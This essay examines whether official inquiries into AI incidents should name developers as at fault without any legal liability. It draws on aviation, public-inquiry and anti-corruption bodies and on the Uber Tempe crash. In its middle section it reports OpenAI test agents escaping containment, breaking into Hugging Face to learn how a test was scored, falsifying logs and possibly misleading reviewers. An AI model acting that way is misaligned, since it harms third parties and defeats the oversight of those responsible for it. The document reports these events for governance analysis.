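# Should Inquiries into AI Incidents Publicly Name Developers as at Fault Without Legal Liability?

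## Inquiries, findings and legal liability

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes grave harm, a government or an independent body may open an inquiry, which investigates and reports on what happened but cannot convict, fine or award damages. The inquiry may publish a named adverse finding, meaning that it names the company that built the system and concludes that the company did wrong or fell short of what others could fairly expect of it. Should inquiries into AI incidents make such findings about developers that no court has held liable? Bodies that investigate air crashes, public disasters and corruption have faced the same choice for decades and have settled it in different ways.

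An inquiry's report can hurt a company that no court has judged. Customers, investors and regulators can respond to it as soon as it comes out, without waiting for a trial. The company also has weaker defences than a defendant in court. Under New Zealand's *Inquiries Act 2013*, for example, an inquiry may rely on evidence that a court would not admit, and nobody can sue its members over what they report unless they acted in bad faith. The findings have no legal force, but Simpson (2012) notes in *Commissions of inquiry* that they can be highly influential.

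### Three kinds of investigating body

Accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), are permanent agencies that work out why crashes and similar events happened. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other kinds of transport. The President nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, according to the NTSB's page about the board. A statute on govinfo requires the board to establish the facts, the circumstances and the "cause or probable cause" of an accident. The board can subpoena evidence, and it publishes its conclusions about cause with factual records and safety recommendations. Under its regulations, in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 49*, an investigation has no adverse parties and is not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Congress also bars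 the use of the board's reports in damages suits.

European Union law gives investigators similar powers and lists them in more detail. *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) lets the investigator in charge of an air accident call and question witnesses, take control of the flight recorders and have free access to relevant records held by the manufacturer. An AI inquiry without comparable powers would depend on whatever logs and test results the developer chose to hand over.

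A public inquiry is a temporary body that a government sets up to look into one matter. In Britain, ministers set up these inquiries, and the government's *Inquiries Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) give as past examples the 1996 inquiry into the Dunblane school shooting and the 1997 inquiry into the cattle disease BSE. Most inquiries follow an event, but some examine a failure to act. That would matter for AI, where the complaint may be that a company skipped a test or ignored a warning.

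In Australia, Canada and New Zealand, a public inquiry may take the form of a royal commission, which the sovereign's representative appoints on the government's advice. New Zealand typically reserves royal commissions for the most serious matters, according to the Cabinet Manual of its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC). One example is the commission on the Canterbury earthquakes, whose *Royal Commission Inquiry Terms* excluded questions of liability. New Zealand inquiries can summon witnesses and demand documents. Their final reports must contain their findings, and a minister must present the report of a public inquiry or royal commission to Parliament. Since June 2026, the minister has been able to delay a report or leave out part of it if publishing it would obstruct the courts, for example by making someone's trial unfair.

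Integrity commissions are standing bodies that investigate corruption among public officials. The best documented is the Independent Commission Against Corruption of New South Wales (NSW ICAC). A 1988 Act established it, and the state's Governor appoints its commissioners. It can demand documents, compel people to answer questions in private, apply for search and telephone-interception warrants, and hold public hearings. It can also publish a finding that a named person engaged in "corrupt conduct". In a submission to a parliamentary committee, *Reputational Impact on an Individual Being Adversely Named in the ICAC's Investigations*, NSW ICAC (2020) counted 194 investigation reports since 1989 and more than 1,300 such findings against about 850 people.

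The commission stresses in the same submission that it is neither a court nor a disciplinary tribunal. It can only refer evidence to prosecutors or employers, who then decide for themselves. In June 2023, for instance, it found that Gladys Berejiklian, a former premier of the state, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and LSJ, a legal journal, reported that she would not face prosecution. Such a commission would rarely have jurisdiction over an AI developer, except perhaps through the developer's dealings with government. But the commission's record over three decades shows what happens when an official body regularly declares that named people did wrong and no conviction need follow.

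### Cause, fault, accountability and legal liability

Arguments about naming developers often go wrong because people treat four ideas as one. Suppose a flowerpot falls from a man's balcony and smashes the windscreen of a parked car.

- **Cause.** His pot broke the windscreen. If he had fixed it firmly and a freak gust tore the bracket out of the wall, he did nothing wrong, so there is a cause without a fault.
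- **Fault.** Now suppose that he had balanced the pot on the rail, knowing that it wobbled. He fell short of what his neighbours could expect. If nobody finds out whose pot it was, he never has to explain himself, and there is fault without accountability.
- **Accountability.** The residents' association traces the pot, asks him to explain, and records in its minutes that he was careless. He has now answered for what he did before people entitled to judge it. If the car's owner shrugs and buys a new windscreen, there is accountability without legal liability.
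- **Legal liability.** The owner sues, and a judge orders the man to pay.

The minutes are like a named adverse finding on a small scale. They have no legal effect, but everyone in the building can read them, and the man may care more about that than about the price of a windscreen. The four ideas also don't always build on one another, because courts sometimes hold someone liable who was not at fault, as when an employer has to pay for damage caused by an employee's careless driving.

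Some laws explicitly distinguish cause, fault and liability. Under the European air accident regulation, a "cause" is any action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident, and identifying one "does not imply the assignment of fault" or of liability. A European investigator can therefore write that a software error led to a loss of control without blaming anyone for it. Section 11 of New Zealand's Inquiries Act bars an inquiry from determining civil, criminal or disciplinary liability, but expressly allows it to make "findings of fault" and to recommend further steps to determine liability.

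### Two opposite starting rules

In international civil aviation, accident investigators should not blame anyone. The rule is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common standards. Standard 3.1, reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and states that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability". Courts and regulators may still pursue the airline or the manufacturer, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires them to do so in separate proceedings.

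A no-blame investigation can still publish its findings. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the country where an aircraft accident happened investigates it, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built may send representatives. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and may stay confidential. ICAO encourages the investigating country to publish a final report, with findings and causes, within 12 months. If that report finds that a badly designed sensor caused the accident, readers can work out who designed the sensor, even though the investigators don't say that the designer should have done better.

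European legislators gave a practical reason for this restraint in the preamble to their regulation. They explained that air safety depends on feedback from accidents and incidents, that confidentiality protects future sources of information, and that people report more readily in a "non-punitive environment". They also held that information given to a safety investigation should not be used against the person who gave it, so far as constitutional principles and national law allow. On this view, blame deprives investigators of evidence they need to prevent the next crash.

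Section 2 of Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005* bars an inquiry panel from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but its second subsection allows the panel to make findings of fact and recommendations even when readers are likely to infer liability from them. An air accident investigator has a reason to keep a paragraph strictly technical if it will lead readers to blame the manufacturer, whereas a panel under the Act may write it as the evidence requires.

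Annex 13 and section 2 both bar investigators from deciding liability. The *Inquiries Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the aims of a British inquiry as restoring public confidence and preventing a recurrence, which is close to aviation's purpose. Annex 13 also rules out blame, but section 2 does not mention fault, so a British panel may criticise a company by name if the evidence supports it. New Zealand's Act states this permission explicitly.

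### Serious AI incidents, developers and deployers

Governments have not agreed on what an AI incident is. The definition with the widest reach comes from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A serious AI incident, on their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

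- a death, or serious harm to people's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in almost the same terms. Both definitions are based on cause and do not mention fault. In the OECD version, "use" includes deliberate misuse and uses the developer never intended. An event can therefore be a serious AI incident even if the developer did everything anyone could reasonably ask, so opening an inquiry does not imply that anyone was to blame.

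A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards rather than incidents, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main definitions and found the same split in legislation. The European Act covers only harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, also covers some cases in which nobody was harmed. Companies must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the Californian definition.

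If an inquiry's remit includes near misses, it could publicly fault a developer over an event that had no victims. There would then be no families with a claim to an explanation, and only prevention, deterrence and public confidence could justify the damage to the company. Aviation investigators routinely examine near misses because European law obliges them to investigate every "serious incident" in which an accident was highly probable, but they do so under the no-blame rule.

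The developer of an AI system is the person or organization that builds it. European law uses the somewhat broader term "provider". In the current text of the AI Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may also be a company that has a system developed by someone else and markets it under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

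One company can both develop and operate an AI system, but the developer and the operator are often separate, and then an inquiry has to divide responsibility between them. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic system and run it on a type of scan that the developer had warned against. If the system misses a tumour and the patient dies, its output is plainly one of the causes, but most of the fault probably lies with the hospital, unless the developer had buried the warning or knew that customers routinely ignored it. An inquiry would need to see both organisations' records to determine who was at fault.

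### The case for naming and the case against

Supporters of naming argue that the people harmed want to know what happened and who could have prevented it. Even the British notes acknowledge that there is often a strong feeling that an inquiry should determine who is to blame. Supporters also expect exposure to deter misconduct. NSW ICAC argues that officials are less likely to act corruptly if they know that the public will hear of it, and that publicity draws out information. In the three months after it announced a public inquiry into Botany Bay council in 2016, it received 14 reports involving the council, five of them directly relevant. Finally, supporters argue that publicity builds trust. In evidence to the Parliament of Victoria (2025), a witness from the commission objected that when it finds someone corrupt in private, people cannot see the circumstances and form their own judgement.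 The commission is defending its own powers, however, and its arguments about corrupt officials may not apply to software companies.

Opponents say that publicly naming a developer as at fault punishes it without the protections of a trial, and that a later acquittal or dropped case rarely gets as much attention as the original finding. They also worry that witnesses will hold back. Hogan Lovells (2011), a law firm, warned that witnesses who feel exposed to prosecution may give less frank evidence to a public inquiry, or refuse to give any by invoking the privilege against self-incrimination. Engineers at an AI company could do the same to protect their employer's reputation and their own careers. Another objection is that naming the developer could make it a scapegoat. Serious accidents tend to have several causes, and in an AI incident these may lie with the developer, the deployer, a regulator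 and the user. If the report singles out the developer, the others have less reason to change what they do.

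## How AI incidents have been investigated so far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little supervision. The investigations that followed probably gave the public its most detailed account yet of an AI incident, but none of them was an official inquiry. OpenAI investigated itself, invited two outside organisations to study part of the evidence, and agreed with them beforehand what they would look at.

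### The incident and OpenAI's own report

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The AI agents in the test were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nearly all ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company released to the public that month.

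Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it, then announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that the company's own agents were responsible, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

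On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report that reconstructed what the agents had done and tried to explain why the company's safeguards had failed. It had brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check the main findings. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour back to May, more than two months before the attack, and blamed a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend) as much as a failure of security. The company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

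OpenAI wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", and added that it was judging with the benefit of hindsight. The quoted statement is about cause, and means that the attack might not have happened if someone had acted on the signals. Fault depends on whether staff should have acted on them given what they knew at the time, and the mention of hindsight implies that nobody could fairly have expected them to. An independent panel might have agreed, or it might have decided that a careful laboratory would have stopped the test.

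Forlini also noticed that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents and included no code in its report. Hugging Face had included code and other evidence from its systems in the account it published on 29 July.

### The outside review

METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published a 91-page review on the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, did the review at OpenAI's request. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

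Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms of their investigation in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six, which resembled questions METR had already published for such investigations, covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

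The reviewers answered that it had. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40% of its tasks were impossible by the permitted method, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. That shifts some of the explanation from the models to the test. But OpenAI chose the test, started tens of thousands of agents on it and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. None of the seven questions covered whether those decisions were sensible.

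The original plan was for the reviewers to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice to study more data, for six days in all. They say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they asked OpenAI for data, which it supplied. They also could not run the research model that had done most of the damage, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either.

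OpenAI set the period for review as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. This left out the agents' earlier misbehaviour in May and whatever they did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides also agreed to leave out several subjects:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security damage extended;
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly;
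- whether its planned fixes would work.

OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, except for a general description of the review's scope and terms. Where it did so, the reviewers negotiated wording to mark the cut. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions outside the marked places. One marked cut concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. The company also commented on emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made some changes in response. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

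Even so, the public learned things from the review that it would not otherwise have known. According to early accounts, including OpenAI's, the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The reviewers concluded that the agents mostly wanted to know how the test was scored, so that they could pass off false answers as real ones. They also described the missing instructions, which clearly told each agent to exploit its target only through one specified flaw. This counts in OpenAI's favour because it rules out the simplest explanation, that somebody told the agents to break in.

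The three reviewers acknowledged that they had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material because there was too much for them to read themselves. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, although the cases the reviewers found were small experiments. An official inquiry would face the same difficulty, and would need to be surer of its evidence before it criticised a company by name.

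The three reviewers thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. It may well have done so as a study of how the agents behaved, but it could not show whether OpenAI was at fault. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the news site Mission Local that the reviewers had done a good job but had barely addressed the company's organisational failures, and that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

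In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley alleged that the company knew by May that its agents were communicating without permission. Between 4 and 7 July, he wrote, its leaders rebuilt a compromised server and approved a restart of the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing". If that is right, an inquiry into fault would probably start by asking who approved the restart, what they had been told and whether anyone objected. The outside review covered those days, but none of its seven questions concerned the people who made the decision.

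### The dispute over blame

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the headlines about machines going "rogue" were misleading. Khlaaf believes OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident entirely. Khlaaf also thinks that talk of models having their own intentions benefits the company, because it takes the blame off OpenAI and makes its product look powerful.

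Others in AI safety treat the models' behaviour as the main finding. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said in Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the attack caused real harm that nobody intended, and that society does not yet know how to build such agents safely. Cotra, one of the three reviewers, called the attack a major warning shot in a personal post, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

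These views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about fault and the other mostly about cause. If OpenAI tested the agents in an environment that it had good reason to think unsafe, it would be at fault even if the agents pursued aims that nobody had given them. An inquiry could therefore criticise the company without first deciding whether Khlaaf is right that the models have no intentions.

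An inquiry would have to decide how foreseeable the attack was. There is evidence that OpenAI had reason to expect something of the kind. Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, told KQED that the job had included considering what happens when models become good enough to cheat their way through the systems they run on. OpenAI also contributed information to a METR report, published in May 2026, on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some of them by breaking out of test environments.

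In OpenAI's defence, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and Wijk and colleagues judged that together they achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably could not have. Precautions adequate for a single agent may have failed for that reason. This defence is weaker the more OpenAI's staff already knew about the communication in May and June. Khlaaf's claim that ordinary engineering would have prevented the incident is also hard to check from outside, because the review did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

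### What a fuller investigation would need

Shortly after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR published a proposal for investigating such cases, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally led by independent researchers. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were active and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, for instance by checking whether particular stages of training had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's fixes dealt with it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

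That work requires a lot of access, and the review of the Hugging Face attack had only some of it:

| Access that METR asks for | What the reviewers had |
| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
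| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what changes (helpful for the most thorough investigations) | Outside the scope |

With everything in the left-hand column, investigators could probably explain why the agents behaved as they did, but they would still know little about how the company had been run. METR is a technical organisation, and its list reflects that. An inquiry into fault would also need emails, records of who approved each test, any internal warnings and the company's safety rules at the time. Companies rarely volunteer these, so somebody would need the power to demand them.

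In early September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposed in *The Guardian* that Congress create a federal body to investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their article at length. They argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate "the technical facts of the incident and OpenAI's conduct". As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent. The new body would compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, tell the public what had happened and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger and investigate only the incident in question, and the law would shield certain confidential information.

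Arnold and Llerena's model is the NTSB, which does not assign blame. A body that followed it closely would report that OpenAI restarted the tests on a certain date, after certain warnings, and would leave readers to judge. But Arnold and Llerena also want the body to examine the company's conduct, and an account of conduct can easily turn into a verdict on it. The passages in Common Dreams do not resolve this difficulty. Congress would have to decide, as Britain's Inquiries Act does for its panels, whether the investigators could write that OpenAI fell short.

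Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, took a similar view of the existing arrangements in a policy brief on 18 September. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes the investigations of the attack as useful but limited and voluntary, and as leaving important questions open. It recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, specify which data developers must preserve, and try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.

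Kara also recommends requiring developers to make it easier to trace an agent's actions back to whoever was running it. This recommendation has attracted less attention, but it is a precondition for naming anyone. Hugging Face knew for days that agents had attacked it before anyone knew they were OpenAI's. If OpenAI had not found the link in its own records and announced it, there might have been no developer to name.

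### What reporting laws require

Several laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but none requires the authorities to tell the public which company was involved or whether it was at fault.

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, to report serious incidents to the national authority and then carry out their own investigation without altering the evidence. They must report within 15 days of learning of an incident, or within 10 if someone has died and two in the gravest cases, according to the guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting*. Companies that fail to report face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the authorities may make their enforcement actions public, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes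 draft guidance*. A company could therefore be publicly criticised, but for failing to report an incident rather than for causing it.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models that could pose a systemic risk, including the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

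OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written with finished AI systems in mind. The only part that plausibly fits the attack is "serious harm to property", which lawyers tend to read as physical damage, and the attack caused none. The Commission's guidance adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but it is not binding. The Act may also not apply to the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had not put it on the European market. LawAI thinks the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol was a stronger basis for a report.

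This uncertainty has affected reporting. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach in June of an Australian government health portal. Kara notes that even when a company reports an incident, European law does not require anyone outside the company to investigate.

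In California, SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. On 10 August an official from that office told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Three of the law's four categories of incident require physical harm or catastrophic damage, and the fourth, on deceptive models, exempts tests designed to provoke the deception. The duty also applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and there is no public evidence on whether OpenAI's research model exceeded it.

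A report under SB 53 contains little that would help anyone judge a company. The developer must state when the incident happened, why the law covers it, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model, along with a "short and plain" description. The office cannot order a technical investigation, and it publishes only an annual summary that combines the reports without identifying the companies. So even if the attack had qualified, the state would have told Californians only that some kind of incident had occurred, and they would have had to learn from OpenAI or Hugging Face which company was involved.

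LawAI has recommended several amendments, after an executive order directed state agencies to propose changes to the law. The amendments would let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, examine AI systems with the help of outside experts, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and publish its own findings. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years. LawAI separately recommends that the state publish anonymised findings from the reports it receives. Anonymity would not protect a developer much in a case as well known as this one, because readers would recognise the incident. It might work better for near misses that never reach the news, where there is also less reason to name anyone.

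New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, far less than California does. But it uses California's definition of a reportable incident, so developers would probably not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face in New York either.

Because these laws are weak, the public mostly learns of an incident when a company chooses to disclose it or someone else catches it. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents took over a German wiki and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has announced a containment failure. Other developers have reported nothing, but as KQED observed in July, that does not mean nothing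 happened. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a poor guide to which companies are careless, because those that disclose incidents get the bad publicity and one that stays silent may look safer than it is.

### Congress, the states and the White House

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack. Prosecutors can compel evidence, but they usually do so to decide whether to bring a case. If they don't bring one, they may never publish an account of what happened.

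Senator Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, has been more willing to criticise in public. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. His letter called the company's conduct "reckless" before it had answered them. Senators from both parties sent separate queries, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026).

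Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses, so it could in principle examine the decisions that the outside review left out, but it is less suited to weighing fault fairly. Hawley published his conclusion about OpenAI's conduct along with his questions, before the company had answered them, and a senator has no duty to hear the other side first. The investigation's future is also uncertain, because Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and a Republican will no longer chair the subcommittee. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to hold hearings and issue subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026).

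The first bills appeared within days of OpenAI's announcement. One, the Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt AI models. A bipartisan group of six House members proposed that independent auditors, accredited by the Commerce Department, check the security of the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Such audits check a company's general precautions and would not necessarily establish who was responsible for a particular failure.

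The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would have changed what companies must report. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the July version required no harm, and one of those three was loss of control of a model. The attack on Hugging Face would very likely have counted as a critical safety incident. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and that by early December it was one of three major proposals on advanced AI before Congress, none of them law.

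Of the three, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would change an investigator's position the most. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might directly see the kind of records that the METR and Redwood reviewers had to request. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. If that became law, a company in OpenAI's position might have to pay even if no one had shown that it was careless, and a public finding of fault would no longer be the only way to hold it to account.

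The White House has relied on agreements with the companies. On 3 December it said that six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Because the companies will hire the auditors, an auditor who investigates the next incident may work on terms much like those METR and Redwood accepted, unless the standards due in January 2027 change this.

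## How an inquiry says a company was at fault

The hired auditor, federal board or public inquiry that investigates the next serious AI incident will have to decide how strongly to word its conclusions. Investigators can describe only what happened, or they can also explain why, say that a company fell short, or say that the company knew it was falling short. Each addition does the company more harm and needs more evidence.

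In an invented case, a hospital group uses an AI agent to order medicines for its wards. On Monday 2 March the developer updates the agent, and over the next six days it orders double the prescribed dose for 41 patients, two of whom die. The developer's published safety policy requires dosing tests before every update, but the developer skipped them this time. An inquiry could publish any of the first four sentences below, but only a court could issue the fifth.

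| Step | The sentence | What it takes to support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Event | "Between 2 and 7 March the agent ordered twice the prescribed dose for 41 patients, two of whom died." | Order logs and patient records |
| 2. Cause | "After the update the agent sometimes counted the evening dose twice, and the hospitals' pharmacists did not catch the error." | Experiments on the updated agent, and the pharmacists' records |
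| 3. Shortfall | "The developer released the update without the dosing tests that its own policy required, and so fell short of the standard it had set itself." | The policy and the test records |
| 4. Blame | "The developer's managers knew that nobody had run the tests and released the update anyway, to meet a delivery date." | Emails, minutes and testimony |
| 5. Liability | "The developer was negligent and must compensate the patients' families." | A trial |

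The developer's name can appear at every step, so naming a company is not the same as blaming it. The event and cause steps state what happened and why, while finding a shortfall also requires a standard for judging what the company did. Blame concerns what people at the company had in mind, and it can be milder than in the table. For example, "nobody at the developer checked whether the tests had been run" accuses the managers of carelessness rather than of deliberately taking a risk. Even that sentence is not a finding of legal negligence, because a court would also have to decide whether the developer owed the patients a duty of care and whether its carelessness caused the deaths.

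A careful writer can also make a report sound less accusatory without leaving anything out. "The developer did not run the dosing tests before the update" states a fact, and most readers will conclude for themselves that the developer was at fault.

### Uber and the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving unit had fitted the car with its own automated driving system, which was in control at the time. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

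The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) opens with a notice that the board "does not assign fault or blame". The board identified the probable cause as the Uber operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about the tendency of people who monitor a machine to stop paying attention, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

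The inquiry found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time it did, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also programmed the system to hold back hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, and then not to brake hard at all if a crash was unavoidable. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. A few months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

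Much of this goes beyond identifying causes. Calling a safety culture inadequate means judging it against a standard, and the board used at least three: the safety management systems common in aviation, the abilities of the Volvo equipment that Uber had disabled, and Uber's own rules. Uber banned phones at the wheel and caught 18 operators breaking the ban in the ten months before March 2018. But it seldom checked the footage from its in-car cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Its drug-testing policy was "sporadically implemented". In substance, the board found that Uber fell short of these standards, and it kept within its no-blame rule by presenting each failing as part of an explanation.

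Readers did not observe the distinction. Insurance Journal ran the headline *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), although the report disclaimed fault on its second page. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, may have encouraged this reading when he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. A no-blame investigator has little control over how people read its report.

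The order of causes in a report matters too. The board listed the operator first, even though it described her long distraction as a typical effect of monitoring automation and concluded that Uber's safety culture had created the conditions for it. On that evidence, it could have listed Uber first. Investigators in the hospital case would face the same choice between the developer and the pharmacists, who were the last people able to stop the doses.

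Uber fared better in law than the operator did. In March 2019, eight months before the board's report, an Arizona prosecutor wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The prosecutor's office gave no reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

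Uber halted testing everywhere the day after the crash and restarted nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Each car now had two people in it and Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and the company had a new safety department. Uber's own simulation suggested that the revised software would have prevented the crash. These changes came before the board published its finding, so publication cannot have caused them, though investigators had raised their concerns with Uber during the inquiry. In 2020 Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora, for $4 billion (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

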